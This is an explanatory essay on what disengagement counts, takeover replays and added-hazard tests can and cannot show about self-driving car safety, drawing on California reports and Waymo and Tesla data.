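# Counterfactual disengagements in self-driving cars: what a record without takeovers or crashes can and cannot show

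## Disengagements and the two what-if questions they raise

A disengagement is the switching off of automated driving during a trip, by the human or by the system itself. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements, and a company that wants to show that its car no longer needs a human might naturally point to a low count. On an ordinary trip, a self-driving car with a safety driver at the wheel might go down a residential street past a row of parked vans. No child runs out from between the vans, the driver touches neither the wheel nor the brake, and the car reaches the end of the street. The log records no disengagement and no crash. What can we infer from it about how safely the car drives without a human?

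The record shows that the car got down that street, at that hour, with nobody in the way. It does not show whether the car would have stopped for a child. The car may have slowed and moved over as it approached the vans, as a careful driver would, or it may have passed within a metre of them at the speed limit, too fast to brake in time. Either drive would be counted as having no disengagement and no crash. An engineer could tell them apart by using the car's logged speed and position to work out what would have happened if a child had stepped out. If a human would have had to take control, the drive contains what may be called a counterfactual disengagement, a takeover that did not happen but would have been needed had a stated hazard occurred.

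### Who can step in

Makers design every automated driving system to drive only under certain conditions, such as particular kinds of road and traffic, times of day and weather. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, calls these conditions the operational design domain. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, at one time kept its driverless cars near Phoenix to roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less and did not run them in heavy rain or dust storms. A good record under those conditions is no evidence of how the cars would drive outside them, for example in a snowstorm.

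Within its domain, a car's driving is supervised if a human backup can intervene in time to prevent a crash, and unsupervised if nobody can. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) relies on a driver who keeps watch. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of the company's own safety claims, reports more than 793,000 miles driven with this system in eight European countries and no collisions due to its performance. That count leaves out collisions the driver prevented. Waymo, by contrast, was giving rides without a human safety monitor in half a dozen American cities when KQED published *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

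The most familiar backup is the safety driver, whom the California rules call a test driver. This person sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and the system, and must be able to take over at any moment. A company may instead place a monitor in another seat, perhaps with a button that stops the car, or send staff in a following car. Whether these arrangements amount to supervision depends on how quickly the person can act. A monitor whose button brakes the car at once may well prevent a crash, but a worker two cars back with only a radio will not.

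Remote assistance differs from supervision, though the two are easily confused. Under California DMV's definition, a remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, or sets it a new goal, but does not drive it. For example, when a car stops behind a delivery truck, a person in an office might confirm that it may go around. This help usually comes after the car has registered a problem, so it is of no use when the car has failed to detect a child. The same rules define a remote driver, who steers and brakes from a distance in real time. A remote driver could count as a human backup if both the connection and the person are quick enough. Without a backup, the system has to handle its own failures and should reach what the rules call a "minimal risk condition", in which the car is stable and stopped.

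Either the system or the human driver can end automated driving. The system may hand back control when it finds a faulty sensor or reaches the edge of its domain, and the driver may step in over something they see or suspect. A disengagement in which a human assumes control is a takeover. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that drivers started about 89 percent of the disengagements reported in California in 2022 and 84 percent in 2023. In many of these cases the driver took over as a precaution, following instructions to do so whenever in doubt. Such a takeover is evidence that the driver had a doubt, but not necessarily that the car was about to do something wrong. Readers can seldom tell from the reports whether it was, because companies reused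 stock wording. The 8,216 reports for 2022 contained only 238 different descriptions of what had happened.

### What a takeover count leaves out

Any stretch of driving falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the human took over and whether harm would have followed without a takeover.

| | Harm would have followed without a takeover | No harm would have followed without a takeover |
|---|---|---|
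| The human took over | The car does not slow for a cyclist ahead. The driver brakes just in time. | A bus pulls out. The car is already slowing, but the driver is unsure of that and brakes too. |
| The human did not take over | The car turns across the path of a motorcycle while the driver is looking elsewhere, and the two collide. | The car passes the parked vans, and nobody steps out. |

A takeover count adds together the two cells in the top row, so the driver who saved the cyclist and the driver who braked needlessly behind the bus each contribute one. The collision with the motorcycle goes into a crash report. The drive past the vans adds only its distance to the record, which lowers the number of takeovers per mile whether the car crept past the vans or raced past them.

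In practice, companies have not agreed on which disengagements belong in this count. As Khan and colleagues describe, each company testing in California used its own definition of a reportable disengagement, and Waymo used simulation to leave out takeovers where nothing bad would have happened without them. That practice removes most of the takeovers in the top right cell. Sources also disagree about what the old California rule required. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the earlier requirement as covering any deactivation of the automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. Schwall and colleagues, all at Waymo, took the state's term to cover only certain safety-relevant disengagements.

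Two companies with identical cars and equally cautious drivers could file very different totals if they read the rule in these two ways. Apple filed about 73 percent of all the reports for 2022, but we can't tell from that share alone whether it had a poor system, nervous drivers, many miles or a broad definition. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) says the reports give insight into each company's testing and warns that the department did not design them for comparing companies. The reports also left out driving under deployment permits, which are for cars that have moved beyond testing.

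The 2026 rules end disengagement reports because, according to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they gave no "meaningful safety insights". A company must now report a takeover only when the driver is responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This should remove many of the needless takeovers from the figures. It is less clear whether a company must report a takeover prompted by a misjudgment, such as when every component works but the car pulls out into too small a gap.

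None of this covers the bottom right cell. The new measure that comes closest is a count of hard braking, since a car can brake hard and avoid a crash with no human involved. But as the California DMV set it out in February 2026, the measure covered only roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, and a residential street lined with parked vans often has a lower limit. In any case, the car that passed the vans did not brake hard, because it had no reason to.

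### Removing the human, or adding the child

Two what-if questions go beyond the count, and they are easy to run together because both ask what would have happened.

When a human takes over, one can ask what the car would have done had the human left the controls alone. To answer this, engineers replay the drive in simulation from the moment of the takeover, with the automated system still in charge. This is post-disengagement simulation, which Schwall and colleagues call "counterfactual disengagement simulation". Engineers use it to estimate which takeovers in the top row of the table prevented harm and which were needless. It applies only to drives in which a human took over.

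Now suppose that nobody took over, as on the street with the vans. The what-if question then adds an event instead of removing one. If a child had come out from behind the third van when the car was level with the first, would a human have had to intervene? This question separates the uneventful drives in the bottom right cell that had margin to spare from those that were uneventful only because no child came out, a distinction the table does not make. In the worst of these drives, the safety driver would have had to take over before the child was visible, when the car was merely going too fast past a row of vans, and hardly any safety driver would have done so.

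The two questions require different assumptions. A replay starts from a real situation and requires guesswork only after the takeover, when the simulated car departs from what the real one did and the people around it might have reacted differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) addresses the closely related problem of predicting what a car's front camera would have recorded if the car had braked or accelerated when it did not. The method assumes that everyone else behaves as recorded, which the paper justifies on the grounds that the prediction covers only the second or so after the change, about as long as a driver needs to react. Over longer periods, that assumption becomes hard to defend.

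A what-if question that adds a hazard, such as a child running into the road, starts from invented conditions. Someone has to decide where and when the child appears and how fast the child is moving, and these choices can determine the result in advance. Any car would fail if the child appeared a metre in front of the bumper, and almost any car would pass if the child were fifty metres away. A failure therefore means little unless we know how a good human driver would have fared in the same conflict and how often children run out on similar streets. That frequency is the exposure to the hazard, which can be expressed as occurrences per million miles.

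Researchers have begun to test the added-hazard question on driving software. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and used image-editing software to add hazards, such as a hidden pedestrian who enters the car's path, without changing the rest of the camera view. The study then ran seven planners, the programs that choose a car's path, on the edited scenes. Across 3,181 scenes, the chosen paths entered the danger zone 78 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the planner. These rates don't show how cars now on the road would do, because the planners are research programs and the test checked only their predicted paths, without simulating the rest of the drive.

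One detail of the method bears directly on the street with the vans. A human had driven each of the originally recorded scenes without trouble, and ordinarily that human's path would be the standard for scoring the planner. Once the hazard was in place, Luo and colleagues could no longer treat that faultless drive as a standard of safe driving, because its path might go straight through the spot where the pedestrian now stood. They scored the planners on clearance from the hazard instead.

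The added hazard can be smaller than this. In one question from *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a car is cruising normally past a truck parked on the other side of the road. The question is whether the car could have carried on without adjusting its steering if the truck had drifted half a lane toward the center line.

Writers use "counterfactual" in different senses. Luo and colleagues use it for an added hazard, and Waymo's 2020 paper uses it for a removed takeover. *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* (2020) builds "counterfactual worlds" by exchanging the driving policies (the rules for choosing actions) of the vehicles in a scene. Waymo has also applied the word to simulations that put its software into reconstructions of crashes between human drivers. Writers have not settled on "counterfactual disengagement" as the term for a takeover that would have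 been needed if a hazard had been present, and no one can be credited with coining it in that sense. A reader who meets the phrase elsewhere has to check whether it refers to a removed takeover or an added hazard.

The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) sets out five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full driverless service, and disengagements are one of the measures that determine whether a company advances. Under California's new rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy an ordinary car. For a heavy vehicle, the requirement is 500,000 miles in each phase. The company must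 also submit a safety case.

Such requirements rest on four views of what shows that a car is ready to drive without a human. The first is that a long record without takeovers or crashes is enough. The second relies on replaying each real takeover without the human and judging the car by what it would have done. The third relies on testing the car's ordinary drives against hazards that did not occur. The fourth relies on a safety case from the company, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

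## The view that a long record without takeovers shows a car is ready

The main reason to think that a long, clean record shows a car is ready is that public roads present hazards nobody thought to include on a test track. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning*, a company post about its testing in 2016, mentions cars driving the wrong way down the road and horses crossing in front of the vehicle. Few engineers would have included the horses in a list of test scenarios. One drive past a row of parked vans without incident proves little, but a fleet that passes enough parked vans will eventually encounter a child stepping out from between them.

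Large fleets meet rare events. Tesla counts about 1.9 billion miles driven with FSD (Supervised) in North America in the first ten months of 2025. A hazard that occurs once in ten million miles would have occurred about 190 times in that distance, far more often than any single driver could meet it in a lifetime.

A falling takeover rate also plausibly reflects real improvement. Waymo described creating hundreds and sometimes thousands of simulated variations of each disengagement, changing the positions and speeds of the other road users, to find the cause and fix it. If the fix works, the safety driver has one less reason to step in. Drivers also take over as a precaution, which raises the count and tends to make the car look worse than it is. When cautious drivers on busy streets still seldom intervene, the most likely explanation is that the car drives well.

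### What California has asked companies to report

Most of the public figures come from California. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* sets out the state's former rule, under which a deactivation of automated driving counted if the car detected a failure of its own technology or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. This wording is closer to Waymo's narrow reading of the rule than to the state's later description of it, but each company still had to decide when safe operation had required a takeover.

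Every company with a testing permit had to file a report by 1 January covering the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, a plain description of the cause, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. The company also listed the miles each car had driven each month. Companies and journalists usually quote miles per disengagement, which is the miles driven divided by the number of disengagements.

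According to the California DMV, these reports left out driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation. They also left out any system below Level 3 on the engineering society SAE's scale of driving automation. Level 3 is the lowest level at which the system does the whole driving task itself. FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so the reports contain none of its miles.

The statewide totals also vary widely from year to year. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports 4,498,066 test miles for the year to November 2024, including 552,895 without a safety driver. The totals for the years before and after were both above 9 million. One large company could cause such a change by pausing its tests or by moving its cars to a deployment permit, under which the reporting duty did not apply.

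Under California's new rules, approved on 28 April 2026, companies must report takeovers for system failures to the DMV every month, with the time, coordinates and cause of each one. They must report a takeover even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have followed, so they can no longer use simulation to lower their count. Monthly reporting begins 120 days after the rules take effect, which means late August 2026 if they took effect on the day of approval.

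Companies must still report their miles, so anyone will be able to calculate miles per reported failure. But that figure can't continue the old series because it leaves out takeovers that weren't caused by a system failure. For driverless test cars, which have nobody on board to take over, companies report each time a car gets stuck in the road.

### From 341 disengagements to one in 11,017 miles

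Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, reported 341 disengagements in its first California report. The table gives the company's figures from then on, combining those in Waymo's post on 2016 with those in its later post on 2018. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published rates.

| Year | Miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 425,000 | 341 | about 1,250 |
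| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | about 5,100 |
| 2017 | 352,000 | about 63 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 |

Waymo's rate first fell from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles, and the distance between disengagements grew almost ninefold over the whole period. This is probably the best evidence that the metric can track progress, because it covers one company in one state over only a few years. Easy roads do not explain the early gain, since Waymo reported that it spent almost all of its driving time in 2016 on complex urban or suburban streets.

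Even so, the rate improved less steadily than the headline figures suggest. It hardly improved in 2017, when the company drove little more than half as far as in 2016. In 2018 the rate halved, but the number of disengagements rose because the cars drove more than three times as far, so someone who followed only the count would have thought the system was getting worse.

### Coast to coast without an intervention

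In January 2026 a Tesla running FSD (Supervised) drove about 2,800 miles from Los Angeles to New York without its driver intervening. A few years earlier, hardly anyone would have expected this of a car on sale to the public. A car that can cross a continent by itself naturally seems nearly ready to do without the driver.

However, one crossing is a small sample. If takeovers come at random, a car that needs one every 2,800 miles on average will finish the trip without any about 37 percent of the time. A car that needs one every 1,000 miles will do so only about 6 percent of the time. If twenty owners of cars like the second one attempt the drive, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one will succeed, and we are likely to hear from that owner rather than the others.

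A much weaker system can also produce clean trips. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Volkswagen van that ran open-source driving software on a suburban route of about 10 kilometres. Over 26 rides and 236 kilometres, humans intervened 30 times, or once every 8 kilometres. The van was clearly not ready, yet it completed six of the 26 rides without a disengagement. A passenger who took only one of those six rides could not have told how poor the system was.

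The coast-to-coast drive is far longer than those rides and rules out a system as weak as the van's. But it can't distinguish a car that needs help every few thousand miles from one that needs it every few million, and a driverless car would have to be much closer to the second.

### Tesla's evidence for European approval

Tesla has offered European regulators evidence from far more than a single trip. It combines crash rates from customers in North America with two testing programmes in Europe. The company wants exemptions from R171, the regulation for systems that assist a driver, so that the car could, for example, start a lane change by itself without asking the driver to put their hands on the wheel.

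The North American study compares FSD (Supervised) with Teslas that people drove themselves on the same class of road. On highways, Tesla reports 0.118 major collisions per million miles with the system and 0.213 for human-driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. On local streets, the figures are 0.597 and 0.999. A collision is major if an airbag or a similar restraint deploys. Tesla attributes a collision to the system if it was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so a last-second handover doesn't improve the record.

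Tesla claims that its system had no collisions in Europe while trained staff supervised it. Tesla's page gives the distance as 793,000 miles in one place and about 994,000 in another. At the rates Tesla gives for its European customers driving themselves, a million miles of similar driving would produce only about one collision of any severity. Tesla's trained operators also drove nearly two million miles in Europe by hand, to collect training data, and had no collisions. A clean record over this distance is therefore roughly what a careful human driver would produce with or without the system.

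The other European programme is more informative because Tesla chose hard routes and scored the system on each listed road feature. Between June and November 2025, safety drivers repeatedly took cars around fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Tesla had not trained the system on these routes. Each encounter with a listed feature, such as a crosswalk or a roundabout, counted as one test. The car passed if it handled the feature without a disengagement and failed if the driver had to step in to keep the drive safe or legal.

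Tesla reports more than 230,000 such tests, a pass rate above 99 percent and no safety-critical events. The failures in its table add up to 2,267. Based on the route lengths and number of runs, the cars drove about 22,900 kilometres and failed about one test every 10 kilometres. There may have been fewer takeovers than failed tests, because one takeover at a junction could count as a failure on the traffic light, crosswalk and intersection tests. But Tesla counted only disengagements that fell within a listed test.

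The pass rate and the distance between failures describe the same drives but give very different impressions. A car that encounters ten road features per kilometre can pass 99 percent of them and still need help every 10 kilometres. Traffic lights account for 846 of the failures, about one for every 40 lights. That rate can be acceptable in a supervised system if the driver is alert, but not in a car without a driver.

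Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust its fleet figures for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that owners choose when to switch the system on. If they tend to drive manually in heavy rain, the system gets the easier miles. Tesla therefore asks readers to treat the comparisons as associations, not as proof that the system caused the lower crash rates. It also warns that the fixed routes, which it chose for their difficulty, do not represent ordinary driving.

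Tesla also points to a falling disengagement rate as a sign that the system is becoming safer. It cites its fourth study for that rate, but the study contains only figures on driver fatigue. The application is, however, for a supervised system, and Tesla argues that the driver's ability to take over is part of what makes it safe. Its evidence concerns whether the car and an alert driver are safe together. Using it as evidence about the car alone requires a further argument about what the driver contributed.

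### How the count can fall while the car stays the same

The simplest way to lower a takeover rate is to drive on easier roads. The van in the tests by Seegert and colleagues needed help mostly at low speeds, near traffic lights and stationary objects, so a company could improve its average just by adding highway miles. Tesla's crash figures allow a rough estimate of how much the mix of roads can matter. In 2025 the system drove 63 percent of its North American miles on highways and had about 0.20 major collisions per million miles overall. If its miles had been split among road classes like those of human-driven Teslas, the same software with the same collision rate on each class would have had about 0.26, nearly a third more.

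The definition of a disengagement can also change the record. Five of the van's 30 disengagements happened when it had stopped safely but could not find a way onward, and a remote operator got it moving again. Seegert and colleagues counted these because a stuck car is a failed trip, but a company that cared only about danger might reasonably leave them out. In another six, the safety driver was overcautious, and the logs showed that the van had been driving safely and legally. Leaving out these eleven raises the distance between disengagements from about 8 kilometres to more than 12, without any change to the van.

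Instructions to drivers are harder to see from outside. Suppose a company tells its safety drivers to wait a second longer before stepping in. Some takeovers will disappear because the car was about to brake anyway. In other cases the driver will still have to act, with a second less to do it. The published rate improves, while people on the road are, if anything, in more danger. A regulator who rewards low counts gives companies a reason to issue this instruction, and can't tell from the count alone whether they have.

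Companies also update their cars' software often, so a record of several years combines the driving of many different systems. Miles driven on an old version are good evidence about a new one only if the update didn't change the relevant behaviour, which is hard to establish for a system that learns to drive from examples. The drive from Los Angeles to New York in January 2026, for example, is only indirect evidence about later versions of Tesla's FSD (Supervised), such as 14.3.9, released that September.

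### What the companies say against the metric

Waymo published its disengagement rate with evident pride but told readers not to rely on it too heavily. In its post on 2018, Waymo argued that progress depends on a wider range of evidence than disengagements alone. It said disengagements are "actually a good thing" when a company enters new territory or gives the car a new skill, because each one exposes a weakness that engineers can fix. A company that judged itself by the rate would keep its cars on streets they already handled well.

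The argument is sound, but an outsider might be uneasy that it lets a company take credit when its disengagement rate falls and blame more ambitious testing when the rate rises. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reports that Nuro, a self-driving company working with Uber on a robotaxi service, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The group treats this as a sign that the technology is unproven. Nuro may have got worse, or it may have moved to harder streets to prepare for the new service, and the two figures fit both explanations equally well. Anyone who accepts Waymo's defence of a rising rate must also accept that a falling rate can come from easier driving.

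The California DMV records other objections to the old reports. Stakeholders pressed for the switch to reporting system failures because the old reports risked obscuring important events among routine deactivations. They also called the reporting burdensome. Companies have an interest in reporting less, but the complaint about routine deactivations is hard to dispute when one overcautious driver can add a fifth to the total.

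Hawkins defended the reports in *California's self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they're better than nothing*, an article for The Verge, calling them the public's best view of a slow and often opaque process. A year later, in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, Hawkins took the general dislike of them as a reminder of how few other ways there were to measure success. These seem like good reasons to publish the numbers, but they don't make the numbers a test of whether a car is ready.

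### When the car tries again

A recent change to Tesla's software illustrates several of these difficulties. FSD (Supervised) can display the warning "Take Over Immediately", which tells the driver to take the wheel at once. Tesla has added a recovery feature, so in some situations where the car used to hand over control, it now tries again. If the car lost track of its lane halfway through a junction, the old software would sound the alarm, the driver would steer through, and the log would record a takeover. With the new feature, the car would slow, find the lane again and drive on without a takeover to record.

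The recovery feature may well be a real gain, because a car without a driver has nobody to hand over to and must either recover by itself or come to a safe stop. Seegert and colleagues use one category for takeovers in which the system misbehaved briefly but would probably have returned to a safe state without help. If the feature removes only takeovers of this kind, the count falls because the driver's help was not needed.

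Other failures do not pass so quickly. Twice in the van's tests, the link between the software and the vehicle broke while the software was steering, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. There was no time for a second attempt. The link broke a third time at a traffic light, and only a complete restart could have fixed it.

Retrying is most worrying when the car still has the same mistaken picture of the road. If it has failed to detect a cyclist, its new plan will also fail to account for the cyclist. The old alarm would at least have made the driver look up. If the car now retries without an alarm, the driver gets no warning and the log shows no takeover, so the count improves as much as it would after a genuine recovery.

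To tell these cases apart, an engineer has to examine how often a retry ended well without the driver's help, how close the car came to other people during it, and whether the driver took over a few seconds later. The fairest comparison would be between the takeovers under the old software and the total of retries and takeovers in similar situations under the new. If the new total is lower, the car gets into trouble less often. If only the takeovers have fallen, the car gets into trouble as often as before, and the case for progress depends on how safely it recovers.

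The September 2026 release makes the count even harder to interpret. Gear Live's *Tesla’s FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You’re the One Driving* (2026) reports that the system can switch itself back on if it judges that the driver turned it off by accident. This could remove meaningless disengagements, such as those caused by a knee knocking the wheel, but a wrong judgment would undo a takeover that the driver intended. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* reports that the same release lets the system steer to avoid an imminent crash while a human is driving. A count of human interventions would not include these takeovers by the software.

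California's new reports would not show whether a car with a long record without takeovers is ready, even among the cars they cover, because the DMV asks companies to report a system failure only when a test driver responded to it. If a test car recovers from a system failure by itself, the company has no takeover to report, whether the recovery was skilful or lucky.

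## The view that each takeover should be replayed without the human

A takeover count includes both takeovers that prevented crashes and needless ones, so a natural remedy is to check which kind each takeover was. On this view, the important figure is how often the car would have hit something if the human had not intervened. A company with a thousand needless takeovers would then look better than one that drove the same distance and had ten takeovers that prevented crashes.

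Drivers take over for reasons that have little to do with danger. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta, an earlier version of FSD (Supervised). Some had taken over because the car steered towards traffic in the next lane or ran a red light. Others were in a hurry, felt like driving, had an uneasy passenger or were embarrassed by how the car was behaving in front of other people. These users were customers found through online forums, whereas a company's trained safety drivers presumably don't take over just because they feel like driving, though they do take over as a precaution.

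### Google's thirteen averted contacts

Google sorted its takeovers in this way for its first California report. In 69 of the 341 disengagements in that report, the test driver took control for safety reasons. According to Fortune (2016), Google ran these 69 through its simulator and concluded that in 13 of them the driver had prevented the car from touching something. It blamed its own software for ten of the 13 and another driver's recklessness for the other three. Two of the 13 involved traffic cones.

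By this estimate, about four in five of the safety takeovers had not prevented a contact. The remaining 13 also gave Google a better measure of progress than the full count did. Eight of them occurred in the roughly 55,000 miles that the cars drove in late 2014, and only five in the 370,000 miles they drove in the first eleven months of 2015. The rate therefore fell from one averted contact every 7,000 miles to one every 74,000. Even with so few events, that improvement is too large for luck to explain, though easier routes could account for part of it.

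The company continued the practice after it became Waymo. Its later report to California, quoted in *Look What's Making Self-Driving Cars Freak Out* (May, 2018), describes a simulator that can "replay" each incident and predict what the car and the people around it would have done without the takeover. In 2020, Waymo published a fuller account of how it does this.

### How Waymo replays a takeover

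Schwall and colleagues start from the instant before the safety driver intervened. The car's log records its position, orientation, speed and acceleration at that instant, along with its sensor data. Engineers load these data into a simulation and let the driving software continue from there to find the path the car would have followed without the intervention.

For the published results, Waymo replayed each takeover with the software version the car was running at the time. A newer version would probably have done better, but Waymo had improved it by studying these same takeovers, so they would not have been a fair test of it. The results therefore mainly describe how the cars drove in 2019.

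The engineers then compare the simulated path with the recorded movements of other road users. If the car's simulated position never overlaps with another road user's recorded position, they count the takeover as contact-free. An overlap means only that a collision was possible, because the other road users were responding to what the safety driver did after taking over and might well have responded differently to the automated car.

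Where there is an overlap, Waymo replaces the other person's recorded motion with a model of how people try to avoid collisions. The simulated person starts with an expectation, for example that the car ahead will keep moving. When events depart from it, they take some time to respond, then brake or swerve as hard as a human could. Waymo calibrated these models on data from real crashes and near-crashes. It has separate models for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different triggers, such as a car braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstruction.

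If the two paths still meet, the engineers estimate how severe the collision would be from what the car would hit, how fast and at what angle. They use the four severity classes of ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. In class S0, injury is unlikely. S1 begins at a 10 percent chance of at least a minor injury, and S3 covers possible critical injuries. Waymo also split S1 by whether an airbag would deploy in any of the vehicles.

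### A car that slows for a pedestrian

Schwall and colleagues use a hypothetical case to explain why a replay needs a model of how other people would react. An automated car with another vehicle behind it detects a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk and begins to slow. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't trying to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. In the replay, the software keeps slowing the car. The vehicle behind follows its recorded path and hits the car, because its driver had no reason to brake during the original drive. A real driver would very likely have noticed the car slowing and slowed too.

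The result of a replay depends heavily on how the following driver is modelled. In an invented example, both vehicles start at 30 miles per hour, 20 metres apart, and the replayed car slows by 2 metres per second every second. If the follower keeps to a steady speed, as in the recording, the gap closes in about 4.5 seconds. A follower who responds after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 3 metres per second per second never gets closer than about 13 metres. A follower distracted by a phone, who responds after 4 seconds, hits the car at a relative speed of about 9 miles per hour, even when braking at 8 metres per second per second, close to the limit on a dry road.

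The log doesn't show which of these drivers to simulate, because the person behind never had to react. Waymo's published results come from deterministic models, which give only one response to a given situation. If the model responds in 1.5 seconds, the replay shows no contact, and the results leave out the driver with the phone.

### What the replays added to Waymo's crash record

Waymo applied the method to its driving near Phoenix. The data cover 6.1 million miles with a safety driver in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. The cars were involved in 20 actual contacts, and the replays predicted another 27 if the safety driver had not taken over. In two of the 20, the safety driver had taken over first and the replay showed a somewhat worse outcome without the takeover. Waymo counted those two by their simulated outcomes, which gives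 18 actual and 29 simulated events, or 47 in all.

| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| S0, no injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| S1, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| S1, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| S2 or S3, more serious injury | 0 | 0 |

A count of actual crashes would have missed five of the eight most severe events, including the worst, in which an oncoming vehicle turned left across the Waymo's path. Fourteen of the 18 actual events were rear-end collisions in which someone ran into the back of the Waymo, ten of them at a relative speed below 6 miles per hour. Anyone who saw only these would have wrongly concluded that the main risk to the car was an inattentive driver behind it. The largest group of simulated events was 14 angled collisions, in which vehicles cross or turn into each other's paths, but only one angled collision actually happened.

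Four of the simulated collisions followed a similar pattern. The Waymo was slowing to turn right, with its signal on, from a lane that was splitting in two or had just formed from two lanes. Another car tried to pass on the right, and the safety driver took over. In the replay, the Waymo turned into the passing car. None of the four appears in the record of actual crashes, but together they suggest that other drivers misread what the car is about to do on this kind of road layout. Waymo says it adds each takeover to a library of scenarios on which it tests later software, so the company can fix this kind of weakness before a crash happens.

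Waymo stresses that another road user broke a rule or made an error in nearly all 47 events, including the eight most severe. In one of those eight, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign, and the simulated car braked from 44 to 31 miles per hour before they collided. But in each of the 27 events where the collision happened only in simulation, the safety driver avoided contact, so the other driver's mistake hadn't made a collision inevitable. Waymo answers that its safety drivers don't show what ordinary motorists would manage. It selects them for good driving records, trains them in defensive driving, monitors them for drowsiness and gives them nothing to do but watch. That is a fair point about which drivers to compare the car with, but a driverless car would still lose the protection of an unusually good driver.

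The paper's most reassuring figure, that the replay produced no contact in more than 99.9 percent of disengagements, needs careful reading. If the 27 contacts were less than 0.1 percent of the total, there must have been over 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Waymo's published rate for California the year before was one in 11,017 miles. The Arizona rate is about fifty times higher because the paper counts every occasion on which automated driving ended, not because the cars had got worse. Many of those disengagements were probably routine, and including thousands in which nothing was at stake raises the percentage without contact. The number of contacts relative to miles driven is therefore the more useful result.

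### Giving each takeover a probability

One way to deal with the driver on the phone is to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. *Safety Measurement for a Counterfactual Risk in Autonomous Vehicle Driving* (2023), a patent application by Tien, Freeman and colleagues, describes a system that does this for takeovers. Two third-party listings link the invention to General Motors. Trea's *Ou Jin*, a page on one of the inventors, gives the applicant as GM Cruise Holdings LLC, the General Motors company behind the Cruise robotaxis. Patent Leaderboard's *Daniel Tien*, a page on another inventor, lists the patent as granted to General Motors on 23 December 2025.

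The system first predicts the paths that the car and the people around it would have taken without the takeover. It can then divide this scenario into short segments and estimate the chance of a collision in each one. The inputs include the speeds of the car and the other road user, the distance between them, how hard each would have to brake and whether either is signalling. The system combines the estimates into a score for the whole takeover, which it can adjust for how soon the collision would have followed. In the patent, "collision" includes near misses, so a score of 0.1 does not mean a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

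In one version, the estimates come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The system learns the weights from past driving, in which each segment has a label *y*, equal to 1 if it ended in a collision or near miss and 0 if it didn't. Training looks for the weights that give the smallest total of

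−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the segment. With natural logarithms, a model that gave 0.9 to a segment that did end in a collision incurs a penalty of about 0.11. A model that gave the same segment 0.1 incurs one of 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most.

Estimating the probability of a collision captures small risks that a single replay misses. Suppose a thousand takeovers each had a 1 percent chance of ending in a collision if the human had done nothing. A deterministic replay might well show no collisions at all, because the most likely outcome of each takeover is no collision. Adding up the probabilities gives ten expected collisions.

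The model is hard to train because nobody knows how a drive would have ended once a human has taken over. It has to learn from similar situations with known outcomes, and often those will be ones in which a driver was watching and chose not to act. If drivers notice signs of danger that the model's inputs leave out, such as a pedestrian looking down at a phone, the situations they let continue were safer than the ones they interrupted. The model would then underestimate the risk in the cases it was built to measure. Tien and colleagues propose checking it against collision rates on different days, at different times and in different regions. That would help, but if those collisions also come from supervised driving, the same bias affects the check. A granted patent does not show that the predictions are accurate.

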